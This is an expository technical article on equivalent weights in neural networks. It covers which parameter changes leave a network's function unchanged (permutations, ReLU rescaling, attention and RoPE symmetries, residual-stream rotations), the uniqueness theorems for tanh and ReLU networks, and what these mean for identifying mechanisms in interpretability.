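# Equivalent Weights and the Identifiability of Mechanisms in Neural Networks

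## What does it mean for different weights to compute the same function?

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers, often billions of them, called parameters. Most parameters are weights, which multiply quantities as they pass from one part of the network to another. Most of the rest are biases, which add a constant. People often use "the weights" to mean all the parameters, including biases. During training, an algorithm changes the parameters in small steps to lower the loss, a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones. People choose the network's layout (its architecture) and the training procedure, but not the parameters' final values, and a list of those values alone explains very little.

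Many settings of a network's parameters give exactly the same function. This has long been known and is easy to prove in simple cases. Its consequences for explaining how a particular trained network arrives at its outputs are less clear. If other weights would have produced the same function, is there still a definite answer about what these weights do?

### Neurons, activations and mechanisms

The simplest useful case is a network with one hidden layer. Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, write it as

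f_θ(x) = Σ_j a_j · σ(w_j · x + b_j)

where θ stands for all the parameters at once and each term of the sum is one hidden neuron, "hidden" because its value is neither the input nor the output. Neuron j multiplies the input x by its input weights w_j, adds its bias b_j, and passes the result through σ, a fixed nonlinear function. The number that comes out is the neuron's activation on that input. The output weight a_j sets how much the activation adds to the final output. A common choice of σ is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. Large language models have many layers and further kinds of component, but they too consist of fixed parameters and of activations that change with every input.

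Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a network's internal computation produces its outputs. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) contrasts it with behavioural study, which uses only pairs of an input x and an output f_θ(x), for inputs from a finite test set. A mechanistic study also uses the network's activations and parameters. It aims to identify mechanisms, which are parts of the network's computation described by what they compute and how they respond to intervention. This definition is loose, and researchers disagree about how to make it more precise.

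The most basic intervention is ablation. A researcher removes or scales down part of the network, for instance by setting a neuron's activation to zero or to its average value, and observes how the output changes. If the network can no longer do some task, that part was necessary for the task, at least with the rest of the network unchanged.

### A many-to-one map

Each setting of a network's parameters gives one function. Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, describe this with a "realization map" ρ, which takes a parameter setting θ to the function f_θ. The fibre of a function f is the set of all parameter settings that ρ sends to f. In many architectures, a fibre contains more than one setting. Two settings in the same fibre are equivalent weights.

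A network with one input, one output and two hidden neurons is enough to see this:

f(x) = 2·ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1)

The first neuron has input weight 1, bias 0 and output weight 2. The second has input weight 1, bias −1 and output weight −1. The function f is zero for negative inputs, has slope 2 between 0 and 1, and has slope 1 after that. At x = 2 the two activations are 2 and 1, so the output is 2·2 − 1 = 3.

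Here are three ways to rewrite the network, each with the same check at x = 2.

| Network | Formula | Hidden activations at x = 2 | Output at x = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2·ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1) | 2, 1 | 4 − 1 = 3 |
| Neurons swapped | −ReLU(x − 1) + 2·ReLU(x) | 1, 2 | −1 + 4 = 3 |
| First neuron rescaled | ½·ReLU(4x) − ReLU(x − 1) | 8, 1 | 4 − 1 = 3 |
| First neuron split | 3·ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1) | 2, 2, 1 | 6 − 2 − 1 = 3 |

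Agreement at one input does not show that two sets of weights compute the same function. For example, 1.5·ReLU(x) also equals 3 at x = 2, but it is a different function. Proving that the rewritings are equivalent requires an argument that covers every x.

The swap leaves the function unchanged because the order of terms in a sum makes no difference. The swapped network is still a different point in parameter space, because a computer stores the parameters as an ordered list and the swap moves numbers to other places in that list.

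The rescaling multiplies the first neuron's input weight by 4 and divides its output weight by 4. It works because ReLU(4x) = 4·ReLU(x) for every x. Any positive factor would work, so the equivalent settings form a continuous curve. A negative factor fails because it reverses which inputs give the neuron a positive activation. The bias must be multiplied by the same factor as the input weight, but the first neuron's bias is zero, so it doesn't change here. Sigmoid and tanh do not scale this way, so the same rescaling would change what a network using them computes.

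To split the neuron, one makes a second copy with the same input weight and bias and divides the output weight between the two. The general condition, given by Theiss and colleagues, is that the copies' output weights must add up to the original one. Here 3 + (−1) = 2, but 1 and 1 would also work, as would 1,000 and −998. The split network has three neurons instead of two, so it belongs to a larger parameter space. If one gives the original an idle third neuron with output weight 0, both become settings of the same three-neuron network and are equivalent weights in the full sense.

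Language models, like toy networks, can compute the same function with different weights. An attention head is the component of a language model that moves information between words. Two of its weight matrices affect the network's output only through their product, as Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024) point out in *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*, and many pairs of matrices have the same product.

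### Equal everywhere, equal on the data, or nearly equal

People use "the same function" for at least three different things, and the number of equivalent weights depends heavily on which one they mean.

In the strict sense, two sets of weights compute the same function if they give the same output on every input, and the three rewritings above meet this standard. *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) defines two networks as functionally equivalent on a stated input domain if they give the same output at every point in it. Stating the domain is good practice because many more networks can be equivalent on a smaller one.

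If all the data for the example lie between 0 and 1, the second neuron's activation is always 0 on the data, so its output weight has no effect there. Changing that weight from −1 to 50 leaves every output on the data unchanged but raises the output at x = 2 from 3 to 54. The two networks are therefore equivalent on the data but not on all inputs. Testing a finite set of inputs cannot by itself rule out such differences. Reports that two large networks behave identically nearly always rest on tests of this kind, and showing that the networks are equal on all inputs normally requires algebra.

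Barez and colleagues make a standard argument for looking inside networks. They write that two models with identical input–output behaviour may compute in radically different ways, one using robust features and the other using brittle shortcuts that fail when the inputs change. But a shortcut that fails on new inputs gives different outputs there, so these two models agree only on the test data, and a wide enough behavioural test could in principle tell them apart. Networks that agree on every input, like the four in the table, are a harder case because no behavioural test can distinguish them.

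Equal loss is weaker still. If the right answer at x = 2 were 4, a network with output 3 and a network with output 5 would have the same squared error there without agreeing on anything. For this reason Bushnaq and colleagues do not use the ordinary training loss to count equivalent weights. They propose a "behavioral loss", which compares a network with parameters θ to the original network, with parameters θ*, on a dataset D of n inputs:

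L_B(θ | θ*, D) = (1/n) · Σ_{x in D} ‖f_θ(x) − f_θ*(x)‖²

The average squared distance between two networks' outputs does not depend on the correct answers. It is zero exactly when the networks give the same outputs on the whole dataset.

The same formula also defines approximate equality if we choose a tolerance ε and accept every θ whose behavioral loss is below it. Bushnaq and colleagues want this looser definition because training stops after a finite number of steps, and they regard the result as an algorithm plus some noise that doesn't need explaining. They mention a small network trained on modular addition (addition that wraps around, as on a clock) whose loss improves when certain parts are ablated. They consider the choice of ε an open problem. One of their suggestions is to train several networks from different random starting points and use the variation among them as a guide.

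Approximate equality needs a domain as well as a tolerance. Raising the first output weight of the example from 2 to 2.01 changes the output at x = 2 from 3 to 3.02. The change is 0.01·x for positive x, so it is at most 0.02 for inputs between 0 and 2 but has no upper limit over all inputs. Small differences also add up, so approximate equality, unlike exact equality, does not sort parameter settings into separate fibres. A hundred such steps take the weight from 2 to 3 and the output at x = 2 from 3 to 5, though each step changes that output by only 0.02.

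### From function to weights, and from weights to mechanism

Whether a function determines the weights that compute it is a separate question from whether given weights determine a mechanism.

Infinitely many settings of the weights compute the function f above, so the function alone cannot determine the weights exactly. Researchers therefore call a quantity identifiable if the stated evidence and criteria fix it uniquely, up to a stated set of harmless differences. For example, the function might fix the weights except for the order and scale of the neurons. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) describes research into the conditions under which a network's function determines its parameters and architecture in this sense, and distinguishes it from the study of the internal structure that different realizations of the same behaviour share.

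The question about mechanisms differs in that the weights are known and fixed. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) ask whether the field's own criteria guarantee a single explanation for a fixed behaviour of a trained network.

Even if a network's function does not determine its weights, the weights may still determine its mechanism. Many computer programs can sort a list of names, and nobody can tell from the sorted list alone which one ran. But someone who can read the program has no reason to doubt what it does just because other programs produce the same list. A researcher who has a network's weights is in a similar position.

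*Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes two small noisy networks with exactly the same statistics relating the input to the output after a fixed delay. In one network the units feed back into one another, and in the other signals pass along a chain. An experimenter who only sets the input and reads the output at that delay gains no evidence about which network is which, however many trials they run. Recording one interior unit as well brings the odds to 20 to 1 in about 17 trials. The ambiguity came from the experimenter's limited access, so it doesn't show that either network lacked a definite way of computing.

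Even with access to the weights, we can be unsure which mechanisms a network contains. The split network from the table has two copies of ReLU(x), with output weights 3 and −1. We can see the copies in the weights, though we couldn't infer them from the function alone. But we might still be unsure whether they are two mechanisms that partly cancel or one mechanism spread over two neurons. This uncertainty is about what counts as a mechanism. It could arise even if every function had exactly one setting of the weights, because people could still disagree about how to divide those weights into parts.

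An argument from equivalent weights to ambiguous mechanisms therefore needs an extra premise. The obvious candidate is that equivalent weights should always receive the same description. This is appealing for the swap, since nobody thinks that renumbering neurons changes how a network works. It is much less obvious for the split, where it would require the same description for a network with a cancelling pair and one without.

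Experiments also show that a network with fixed weights can have more than one explanation that fits its behavior. Méloux and colleagues trained networks on logical functions, keeping them small enough to list every candidate explanation. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. In this one network they found many different circuits (subnetworks) that reproduced its outputs without error, and several consistent ways to read a given circuit as a sequence of logic gates. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that this lack of uniqueness persists in Pythia language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters.

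These results show that some criteria admit several answers, but not that every reasonable criterion would, and Méloux and colleagues discuss stricter ones. It is also unclear whether different circuits always implement different mechanisms. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* treats the structurally different circuits it finds as functionally interchangeable. If their differences are irrelevant to the mechanism, as the order of the neurons is, the mechanism could be identifiable even though the circuit is not. Whether they are irrelevant depends on what a description of a mechanism has to get right, and researchers do not yet agree on that.

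## Which changes to the weights leave the function exactly as it was?

Swapping two neurons in a network with a suitable architecture is a universal symmetry, a fixed transformation of the parameters that preserves the function whatever values the parameters have. Zhao and colleagues require that the transformation g satisfy f(g·θ, x) = f(θ, x) for every parameter setting θ and every input x. Splitting a neuron is not a universal symmetry, because it only works when the network has a spare or duplicate neuron.

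Applying two universal symmetries in turn gives a third, and each has an inverse, so they form a mathematical group. The orbit of a parameter setting is the set of all settings that these symmetries can turn it into.

### Hidden layers

In matrix form, a network with one hidden layer is

f(x) = W₂ σ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂

Each row of W₁ holds one neuron's input weights, and the matching column of W₂ holds its output weights. Now suppose there are invertible matrices A and B such that σ(Az) = Bσ(z) for every z. We can then replace W₁ with AW₁, b₁ with Ab₁ and W₂ with W₂B⁻¹:

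W₂B⁻¹ σ(AW₁x + Ab₁) = W₂B⁻¹B σ(W₁x + b₁) = W₂ σ(W₁x + b₁)

Finding symmetries of this kind therefore means finding the invertible matrices A for which applying A before σ has the same effect as applying some invertible matrix after it. Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, call these matrices the intertwiner group of σ. If the layer had no nonlinearity, every invertible matrix would qualify, but the activation functions used in practice allow far fewer.

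Permutation matrices, which only reorder coordinates, pass through every σ that applies the same function to each coordinate separately. Robert Hecht-Nielsen pointed this out in 1990. Navon, Shamsian and colleagues (2023), in *Equivariant Architectures for Learning in Deep Weight Spaces*, write it out for a network with many layers. If P_m is the permutation matrix for hidden layer m, the new weights and biases are

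W_m′ = P_mᵀ W_m P_{m−1} and b_m′ = P_mᵀ b_m

We can reorder the neurons in each hidden layer independently, but the network's inputs and outputs must keep their order. A layer of n neurons has n! possible orders. Each feed-forward layer of GPT-2 Small, an early language model from OpenAI, has 3,072 neurons, and 3,072! has more than 9,000 digits. The weight settings for these orders are isolated points, so a small change to the weights can't turn one into another.

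If σ is odd, meaning that σ(−z) = −σ(z), as tanh is, then flipping the signs of a neuron's input weights, bias and output weights together leaves the function unchanged. A layer of n neurons therefore has 2ⁿ choices of sign, and 2ⁿ·n! equivalent settings once we include the reorderings. The sigmoid isn't odd, but it satisfies σ(−z) = 1 − σ(z), so a sign flip still works if we adjust the output bias to cancel the leftover constant.

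ReLU allows the positive rescaling seen earlier. Each neuron has its own scaling factor, so a layer of n neurons has n continuous degrees of freedom. Godfrey and colleagues show that the ReLU group consists of exactly the products PD of a permutation matrix P and a diagonal matrix D with positive entries. More generally, if an activation satisfies σ(cz) = c^α σ(z) for every c > 0, we can multiply a neuron's input weights and bias by c and divide its output weights by c^α without changing the function. For the square of ReLU, α is 2.

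Many language models use smoother activations, such as GELU(z) = z·Φ(z), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. GELU(1) is about 0.84 and GELU(2) is about 1.95, so doubling the input more than doubles the output. No fixed output factor can compensate for rescaling the input. For large z, GELU(z) is almost equal to z, so multiplying the input by a positive c would have to multiply the output by c. That would require Φ(cz) = Φ(z) for every z, which is true only when c = 1. Negative factors fail because GELU grows without limit for large positive z and approaches zero for large negative z. According to *Relative Representations* (2024), which relies on the work of Godfrey and colleagues, any matrix that passes through GELU is a permutation times a diagonal matrix. Since the diagonal part cannot rescale anything, only the permutations remain.

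Models in the style of Llama, a family of language models from Meta, replace the simple hidden layer with a gated one called SwiGLU:

f(x) = W_d (SiLU(W_g x) ⊙ W_u x)

Here ⊙ multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate, and SiLU(z) = z/(1 + e^(−z)) is a smooth curve much like GELU. The three matrices are the gate, up and down projections. The output of the up projection does not pass through SiLU, so rescaling is possible again. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (Kim, 2026) shows that multiplying row j of W_u by c and dividing column j of W_d by c leaves the function unchanged. For example, if a channel's gate value is 0.5, its up value is 3 and its down weight is 2, the channel contributes 0.5·3·2 = 3. With c = 10, it contributes 0.5·30·0.2 = 3. Kim takes c to be positive, but the algebra works for any nonzero number. The gate weights must stay fixed, for the same reason that GELU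 neurons cannot be rescaled.

Mixing the channels of a SwiGLU layer generally changes the layer's function. *GaugeQuant* (2026) attributes this to SiLU and the product ⊙, which both act on each coordinate separately. A general rotation commutes with neither.

### Attention heads

A language model keeps a vector of d numbers for each token, which is a word or a piece of one. An attention head of width d_h has four matrices. W_Q, W_K and W_V turn a token's vector into a query, a key and a value, each with d_h coordinates, and W_O turns the result back into a vector of length d. The head scores how much position m should draw on position n by taking the dot product of a query and a key:

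score(m, n) = (W_Q x_m)ᵀ(W_K x_n) = x_mᵀ (W_QᵀW_K) x_n

The softmax function converts the scores for position m into positive weights p_mn that add up to 1. The head's output at m is then

Σ_n p_mn (W_O W_V) x_n

The four weight matrices of an attention head appear only in the products W_QᵀW_K and W_O W_V. For any invertible d_h × d_h matrix M, replacing W_Q with MW_Q and W_K with (Mᵀ)⁻¹W_K leaves the first product unchanged, because Mᵀ(Mᵀ)⁻¹ cancels. For any invertible N of the same size, replacing W_V with NW_V and W_O with W_O N⁻¹ leaves the second product unchanged. The symmetries of each head therefore include two independent copies of GL(d_h), the group of invertible d_h × d_h matrices.

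Suppose a head of width 2 has query (1, 2) and key (3, 0), whose dot product is 3, and M has rows (1, 1) and (0, 1). The query becomes (3, 2) and the key becomes (3, −3), and their dot product is still 9 − 6 = 3. The lengths of both vectors and the angle between them have changed, but the head only uses their dot product.

*Toward Manifest Relationality in Transformers via Symmetry Reduction* (François and Ravera, 2026) allows only rotations and reflections of the queries and keys. It applies the same matrix to both, which preserves dot products only if the matrix preserves lengths. Transforming the keys by the inverse transpose instead, as above, gives the full group.

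An attention layer adds up the outputs of its h heads, so the heads can be reordered in h! ways without changing the function. Coordinates cannot move from one head to another, because each head has its own softmax. In *Interfaces and Modules*, Kozyra and Bronstein (2026) found that an earlier method for encoding networks as graphs did not record which head a coordinate belonged to, so it counted some weight changes that alter the function as harmless relabellings.

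Some models save memory with grouped-query attention, in which each group of query heads shares one key head and one value head. All the query heads in a group must then use the same M, and their output matrices must use the same N, so we can choose only one pair of matrices per group.

Softmax allows another change, because adding the same number to all the scores for one position doesn't change the attention weights. Kozyra and Bronstein note that one can therefore add any vector to a head's key bias, if it has one, since the extra term depends on the query but is the same for every key. One can also change the value bias if one adjusts the output bias to compensate, because the attention weights add up to 1 and the change therefore only adds a constant vector to the output.

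### Are these all the symmetries of attention?

For a single attention layer without biases, the answer is yes at almost all parameter settings. Tran, Vo and colleagues (2024), in *Equivariant Neural Functional Networks for Transformers*, compare two sets of weights with h heads each, under these conditions:

- The query–key width and the value width of a head are no larger than d.
- In every head, the query–key product and the value–output product have full rank, meaning the highest rank that the head's width allows.
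- Within each set of weights, no two heads have the same query–key product.

They prove that the two sets give the same output on every input sequence of any length if and only if their heads can be paired so that paired heads differ only by matrices M and N as above.

The main step in the proof by Tran, Vo and colleagues shows that if a layer's total output is always zero and its heads all have different query–key products, then every head's value–output product is zero. Subtracting one layer from an equivalent one gives a combined layer of 2h heads with zero output. If a head's query–key product had no match in the other layer, its value–output product would have to be zero, which the rank condition excludes. So the heads match in pairs, and paired heads have the same two products. The proof ends with the standard linear algebra result that two full-rank factorizations of the same matrix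 differ only by an invertible matrix in the middle.

The proof also shows why the conditions matter. Two heads with the same query–key product attend in the same way, so only the sum of their value–output products affects the function. We could therefore move part of one head's value–output product into the other's without changing the function. Tran, Vo and colleagues argue that practical models satisfy the conditions because their weights start out random. This is convincing at the start of training, but training could push the weights towards exceptions.

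The theorem also covers only one layer, with arbitrary real vectors as input. Inside a trained model, the vectors that reach a layer are more restricted, so more settings of the weights could give the same outputs for them. Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026) say in *Functional Equivalence in Attention* that they know of no complete list of symmetries across the layers of a deep model.

### Rotary position embedding

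The scores above do not depend on word order. The original transformer, the architecture behind current language models, added a fixed vector for each position to the input. Tran, Bui and colleagues show that this leaves the symmetries of attention unchanged, because it only shifts the layer's input. Most recent models instead use rotary position embedding (RoPE), which removes most of the query–key freedom.

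RoPE splits the d_h coordinates of each query and key into d_h/2 pairs. It rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position, with a different speed for each pair. When the model takes the dot product, only the difference τ = n − m between the positions matters:

score(m, n) = x_mᵀ W_Qᵀ R(τ) W_K x_n

The rotation R(τ) now stands between the two weight matrices, so Mᵀ and (Mᵀ)⁻¹ cancel only if Mᵀ commutes with R(τ) for every τ.

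The M from the earlier example fails this test. Suppose R(τ) turns the key by 90 degrees. The original key (3, 0) becomes (0, 3), and its score with (1, 2) is 6. The rewritten key (3, −3) becomes (3, 3), and its score with (3, 2) is 15.

We can find the matrices that do commute by treating each pair of coordinates as one complex number. RoPE multiplies this number by a complex number of length 1, and multiplication by any other complex number commutes with that. We can therefore rotate a pair in the queries by any angle and scale it by any positive factor s, provided that we rotate the matching pair in the keys by the same angle and scale it by 1/s. *FPTQuant* (2025) explains that reflections are not allowed because they do not commute with rotations. We also cannot mix two pairs that rotate at different speeds. If k pairs had the same speed, any invertible k × k matrix of complex numbers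 could mix them, a case that Yao, Li and Liu (2026) work through in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*.

Each pair thus has two free numbers, an angle and a stretch. Tran, Bui and colleagues prove that, under conditions like those of the earlier theorem, these are the only freedom left between queries and keys, while values and outputs keep all of GL(d_h). They suggest this helps explain RoPE's popularity, since the same number of parameters can express more functions when there is less redundancy. But the argument doesn't show that the additional functions are useful.

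Shifting the key bias no longer leaves the function unchanged either, at least if the model adds the bias before the rotation. The shift then adds a term to each score that depends on the distance to the key, so the term doesn't cancel in the softmax.

### The residual stream

Each token has a vector, called the residual stream, that passes through the whole network. Every attention or feed-forward layer reads this vector and adds something to it. If the layers read it directly, we could apply any invertible matrix U to the stream without changing the function. We would multiply the embeddings and every matrix that writes to the stream by U on the left, and every matrix that reads from it by U⁻¹ on the right. U would have to be the same everywhere because each layer adds its output to what is already there.

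In practice, a normalization step before each reading limits U. RMSNorm divides the vector by the root mean square of its coordinates, which rotations and reflections preserve but a general matrix does not. It then multiplies each coordinate by a learned scale. This scaling does not generally commute with a rotation, so one first merges the scales into the matrices that follow.

LayerNorm also subtracts the average of the coordinates. That average is the dot product with a vector of ones, divided by d, so U must also keep the vector of ones in place. van Nierop (2024), in *Transformer models are gauge invariant*, concludes that the remaining rotations are those of a space with d − 1 dimensions. But LayerNorm also adds a freedom, because if every reader subtracts the average, a layer can add the same number to all d coordinates of the stream without changing the output.

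François and Ravera include biases among the features that prevent a change of basis from preserving the function. A bias does prevent this if left unchanged, but biases that write to the stream are parameters and can be rotated with it. Fixed position vectors, however, are an obstacle because they are not parameters and cannot be rotated. Kim leaves symmetries of the residual path out of his tests because implementation details can make them approximate. One such detail is the small constant that normalization layers add to avoid dividing by zero. It does not affect rotations, which preserve the sum of squares, but it makes multiplying the whole stream by a constant only an approximate symmetry.

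### Counting the free dimensions

We can measure the continuous symmetries by counting the independent directions in which the weights can move without changing the function. Reorderings and sign flips do not add to this count.

| Part of the network | Allowed continuous change | Free dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| GELU or tanh layer, n neurons | None | 0 |
| ReLU layer, n neurons | Positive rescaling | n |
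| SwiGLU layer, n channels | Rescaling between up and down projections | n |
| Query–key pair, no RoPE | Any invertible matrix | d_h² |
| Query–key pair, with RoPE | One turn and one stretch per coordinate pair | d_h |
| Value–output pair | Any invertible matrix | d_h² |
| Residual stream, RMSNorm | Rotation | d(d − 1)/2 |
| Residual stream, LayerNorm | Rotation that fixes the vector of ones | (d − 1)(d − 2)/2 |

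For one head of width 128 without RoPE, the query–key pair and the value–output pair each have 128² = 16,384 free dimensions, for a total of 32,768. With RoPE, the query–key pair has only 128 free dimensions, two for each of its 64 coordinate pairs, and the total falls to 16,512. If the residual stream is 4,096 wide, the head has 4 × 128 × 4,096 = 2,097,152 weights. The number of free dimensions is about 1.6% of the weight count without RoPE and 0.8% with it.

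For a whole model with L layers of h heads, van Nierop calculates the number of free dimensions as 2·L·h·d_h² + (d − 1)(d − 2)/2. GPT-2 Small has 12 layers of 12 heads, with d_h = 64 and d = 768. This gives 1,179,648 + 293,761 = 1,473,409 free dimensions, or 1.3% of the parameters. The second term, which is for the residual stream, assumes that the embedding and unembedding matrices can change independently. GPT-2 uses a single matrix for both, so in general it would first have to be split into two separate copies.

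For the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model, van Nierop calculates 201 million. This is too high because the formula is for ordinary attention and LayerNorm, while LLaMA uses RoPE and RMSNorm. The model has 80 layers of 64 heads, with d_h = 128 and d = 8,192. The corrected counts are 655,360 for queries and keys, 83,886,080 for values and outputs, and 33,550,336 for the residual stream. The total is about 118 million, or 0.2% of the parameters, before counting the SwiGLU channels.

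### Rewriting models to compress them

Engineers use these symmetries to make models smaller. Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits by rounding it to a coarse grid, and equivalent weights can round very differently. Suppose a ReLU neuron has input weight 0.4 and output weight 50, and the grid contains only whole numbers. The input weight rounds to 0, so the neuron no longer responds to its input. Rescaling by 10 first turns the weights into 4 and 5, which need no rounding.

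Kim describes several function-preserving rewrites in pipelines for deployed models. One evens out the ranges of weights in neighbouring layers before quantizing them. Another moves large scales out of the activations and into the weights. A third, used in a slicing method, rotates the model's internal vectors before rows and columns are deleted from its matrices. Any damage to the function comes from the rounding or deletion that follows the rewrite.

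The quantization method *GaugeQuant* learns a rotation of the values for each key–value head, to spread out unusually large numbers. It leaves the queries and keys alone, on the grounds that RoPE allows too few rotations there to help much. *FPTQuant*, another quantization method, uses the limited set of rotations and scalings that RoPE allows, and merges them into the query and key weights.

On a real computer, even an exact symmetry can change a network's outputs slightly, because the arithmetic has limited precision. Kim rewrote various classifiers and language models and compared their predictions before and after. The classifiers' predicted labels all stayed the same. In one test of a single layer in GPT-2 Large, the most likely next token changed in 0.0492% of cases, but it never changed in the other language model tests.

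## Does the function determine the weights apart from these symmetries?

Permutations and positive rescalings are the only quasianalytic universal symmetries of a ReLU network made of plain hidden layers, as *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* proves. Quasianalytic transformations are smooth maps determined completely by their derivatives at a single point. Phuong and Lampert (2020), in *Functional vs. Parametric Equivalence of ReLU Networks*, credit Chen and colleagues with proving a similar theorem for tanh networks in 1993, with sign flips in place of rescalings.

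A particular network may also have accidental equivalences, which are changes that preserve the function only because of something special about that network's parameters, such as two duplicate neurons. The function determines a network's weights, up to the universal symmetries, only if the network has no accidental equivalences.

### Tanh networks

The classic uniqueness theorem is about tanh networks with one hidden layer. Such a network is reducible if a narrower one computes the same function, and irreducible otherwise. Any of three defects makes it reducible:

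- A neuron's output weights are all zero, so we can delete it.
- A neuron's input weights are all zero, so its activation is a constant that the output bias can absorb.
- Two neurons have the same input weights and bias, or exactly opposite ones, so we can merge them.

Héctor Sussmann proved in 1992 that the function of an irreducible network determines its weights up to permutations and sign flips. Zhao and colleagues describe this theorem and several later ones like it.

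The proof uses linear independence. If no neuron is constant and no two are duplicates or opposites, then a weighted sum of their activations can be constant only if every coefficient is zero. This can be shown by letting the input x take complex values. tanh is smooth on the real line, but tanh(z) goes to infinity at z = ±iπ/2 and at further points along the imaginary axis, which are called poles. The poles of a neuron tanh(wx + b) have real part −b/w, and the nearest ones are π/(2|w|) away from the real line. For tanh(2x + 1) the nearest poles are at about −0.5 ± 0.79i, and for tanh(x) they are at about ±1.57i.

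We now take the neuron with the largest |w| in the sum. Another neuron can share its nearest poles only if it has the same |w| and the same b/w, which would make it a duplicate or an opposite. No other neuron can therefore cancel those poles, so this neuron's coefficient must be zero. We can then drop it and repeat the argument with the rest. If the network has several inputs, the argument works along almost any line through the input space.

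Uniqueness follows by subtraction, as in the proof for attention above. If two irreducible networks compute the same function, subtracting one from the other gives a sum of tanh neurons and a constant, and this sum is zero everywhere. By linear independence, each neuron in one network must cancel with a neuron in the other that is equal to it up to sign. The two networks therefore have the same number of neurons and differ only in the order and signs of those neurons. The same argument shows that a network with none of the three defects has no narrower equivalent. Because tanh is analytic, two tanh networks that agree on any small open region of input space agree everywhere, so the proof only requires agreement on such a region.

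Charles Fefferman extended the result to tanh networks with many layers in 1994. According to Phuong and Lampert, he showed that the input–output map determines the architecture as well as the weights, up to permutations and sign flips, although this too requires conditions on the weights. Zhao and colleagues report that Albertini and Sontag proved uniqueness in 1993 for activations with σ(0) = 0, σ′(0) ≠ 0 and σ″(0) = 0, which include tanh.

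### What spare neurons allow

A reducible tanh network has continuous families of equivalent weights. Suppose it has d inputs, one output and one neuron more than it needs. If the spare neuron's output weight is zero, its d input weights and its bias can take any values, which gives d + 1 free dimensions, or 785 for a network that takes 784-pixel images as input. If the spare neuron is a duplicate, its input weights and bias must match those of the original, and only the division of the output weight between the two copies is free, which gives one dimension. If the spare neuron is constant, its bias and output weight are free as long as the output bias compensates, which gives two.

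Two spare neurons can also cancel each other if they share their input weights and bias and have opposite output weights. We can then change the shared weights and bias freely and make the output weights as large as we like, which gives d + 2 dimensions in all.

These families meet where one copy of a duplicated neuron carries all the output weight. The other copy then has output weight zero, so its input weights can take any value without changing the function. The full set of equivalent weights is thus made up of pieces of different dimensions, and it is not smooth where they meet.

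One spare neuron is also enough to connect the permuted copies of a network, which would otherwise be isolated points. Suppose neuron 1 computes A, neuron 2 computes B and neuron 3 has output weight zero. We can swap A and B without ever changing the function:

1. Move neuron 3's input weights to those of A, then shift A's output weight from neuron 1 to neuron 3.
2. Move neuron 1's input weights to those of B, then shift B's output weight from neuron 2 to neuron 1.
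3. Move neuron 2's input weights to those of A, then shift A's output weight from neuron 3 to neuron 2.

Şimşek and colleagues proved in 2021 that one extra neuron per layer joins all the permuted copies of a minimal tanh network into a single connected set. Farrugia-Roberts characterized the sets of equivalent tanh networks in 2023. Zhao and colleagues cover both results in their survey.

### Reading weights from the folds of a ReLU network

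ReLU networks need a different argument, because ReLU is not analytic. Their functions are piecewise linear, and the points where the pieces meet provide information about the weights. The function from the first section, f(x) = 2·ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1), bends at 0, where its slope rises by 2, and at 1, where its slope falls by 1. Each bend must come from a neuron whose input crosses zero there. The change in slope equals the neuron's output weight times the absolute value of its input weight.

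The bends do not show which side of the bend the neuron is active on. Since ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z, turning a neuron around changes the function by a linear term. In f nothing can compensate for that term, so f fixes the weights of a two-neuron network up to order and scale. But consider a ramp that rises from 0 to 1 and then stays there:

ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1) = 1 + ReLU(−x) − ReLU(1 − x)

Here the linear terms from the two neurons add up to a constant, which the output bias absorbs. Both networks are irreducible, because two bends require two neurons, but no permutation or positive rescaling turns one into the other. They also compute the function differently. At x = 3, the first network subtracts an activation of 2 from an activation of 3, while in the second both neurons are off and the output equals the bias.

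Such coincidences are rare in networks with one hidden layer. *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks* (Gegenfurtner, Grillo and Montúfar, 2026) cites a 2020 theorem by Petzka and colleagues that, for almost all weights, permutations and positive rescalings are the only symmetries.

With two or more inputs, the bends become folds. A first-layer neuron folds the function along a straight line, or a hyperplane if there are more than two inputs. A second-layer neuron's fold changes direction where it crosses a first-layer fold, because the first-layer neuron switches on or off there. So when two folds cross and only one changes direction, that one belongs to the later layer.

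Phuong and Lampert use this to prove a theorem about networks with one output whose layers never get wider from the input onwards and have at least two neurons each before the output. For any such architecture, they construct a network whose folds cross often enough to reveal which layer each neuron is in. Any other network with the same architecture that computes the same function on a bounded open region must have the same weights up to permutation and positive rescaling, unless it belongs to a degenerate class of measure zero. The theorem does not establish how common such identifiable networks are. *Parameter identifiability of a deep feedforward ReLU neural network* (2021) instead gives geometric conditions under which two given networks that agree on a region must be equivalent in this sense.

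Grillo and Montúfar (2026), in *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters*, remove most of the restrictions on architecture. If the input and every hidden layer have width at least two, there is an open set of parameter settings that can be recovered from their functions up to permutation and rescaling, even when degenerate networks are included among the alternatives. An open set has positive volume, but this one could still be a very small part of parameter space, and Grillo and Montúfar say that its volume is not yet well understood.

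### Hidden symmetries

The remaining parameter settings can have more equivalent weights than permutation and rescaling supply. Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick (2023), in *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks*, call the extra freedom a hidden symmetry. It is an accidental equivalence in the sense used here, though it need not be rare. They describe four ways in which it can arise:

- A neuron never activates. For example, a second-layer neuron with negative input weights and a negative bias is always off, because the activations it receives are never negative. Small changes to its weights then have no effect.
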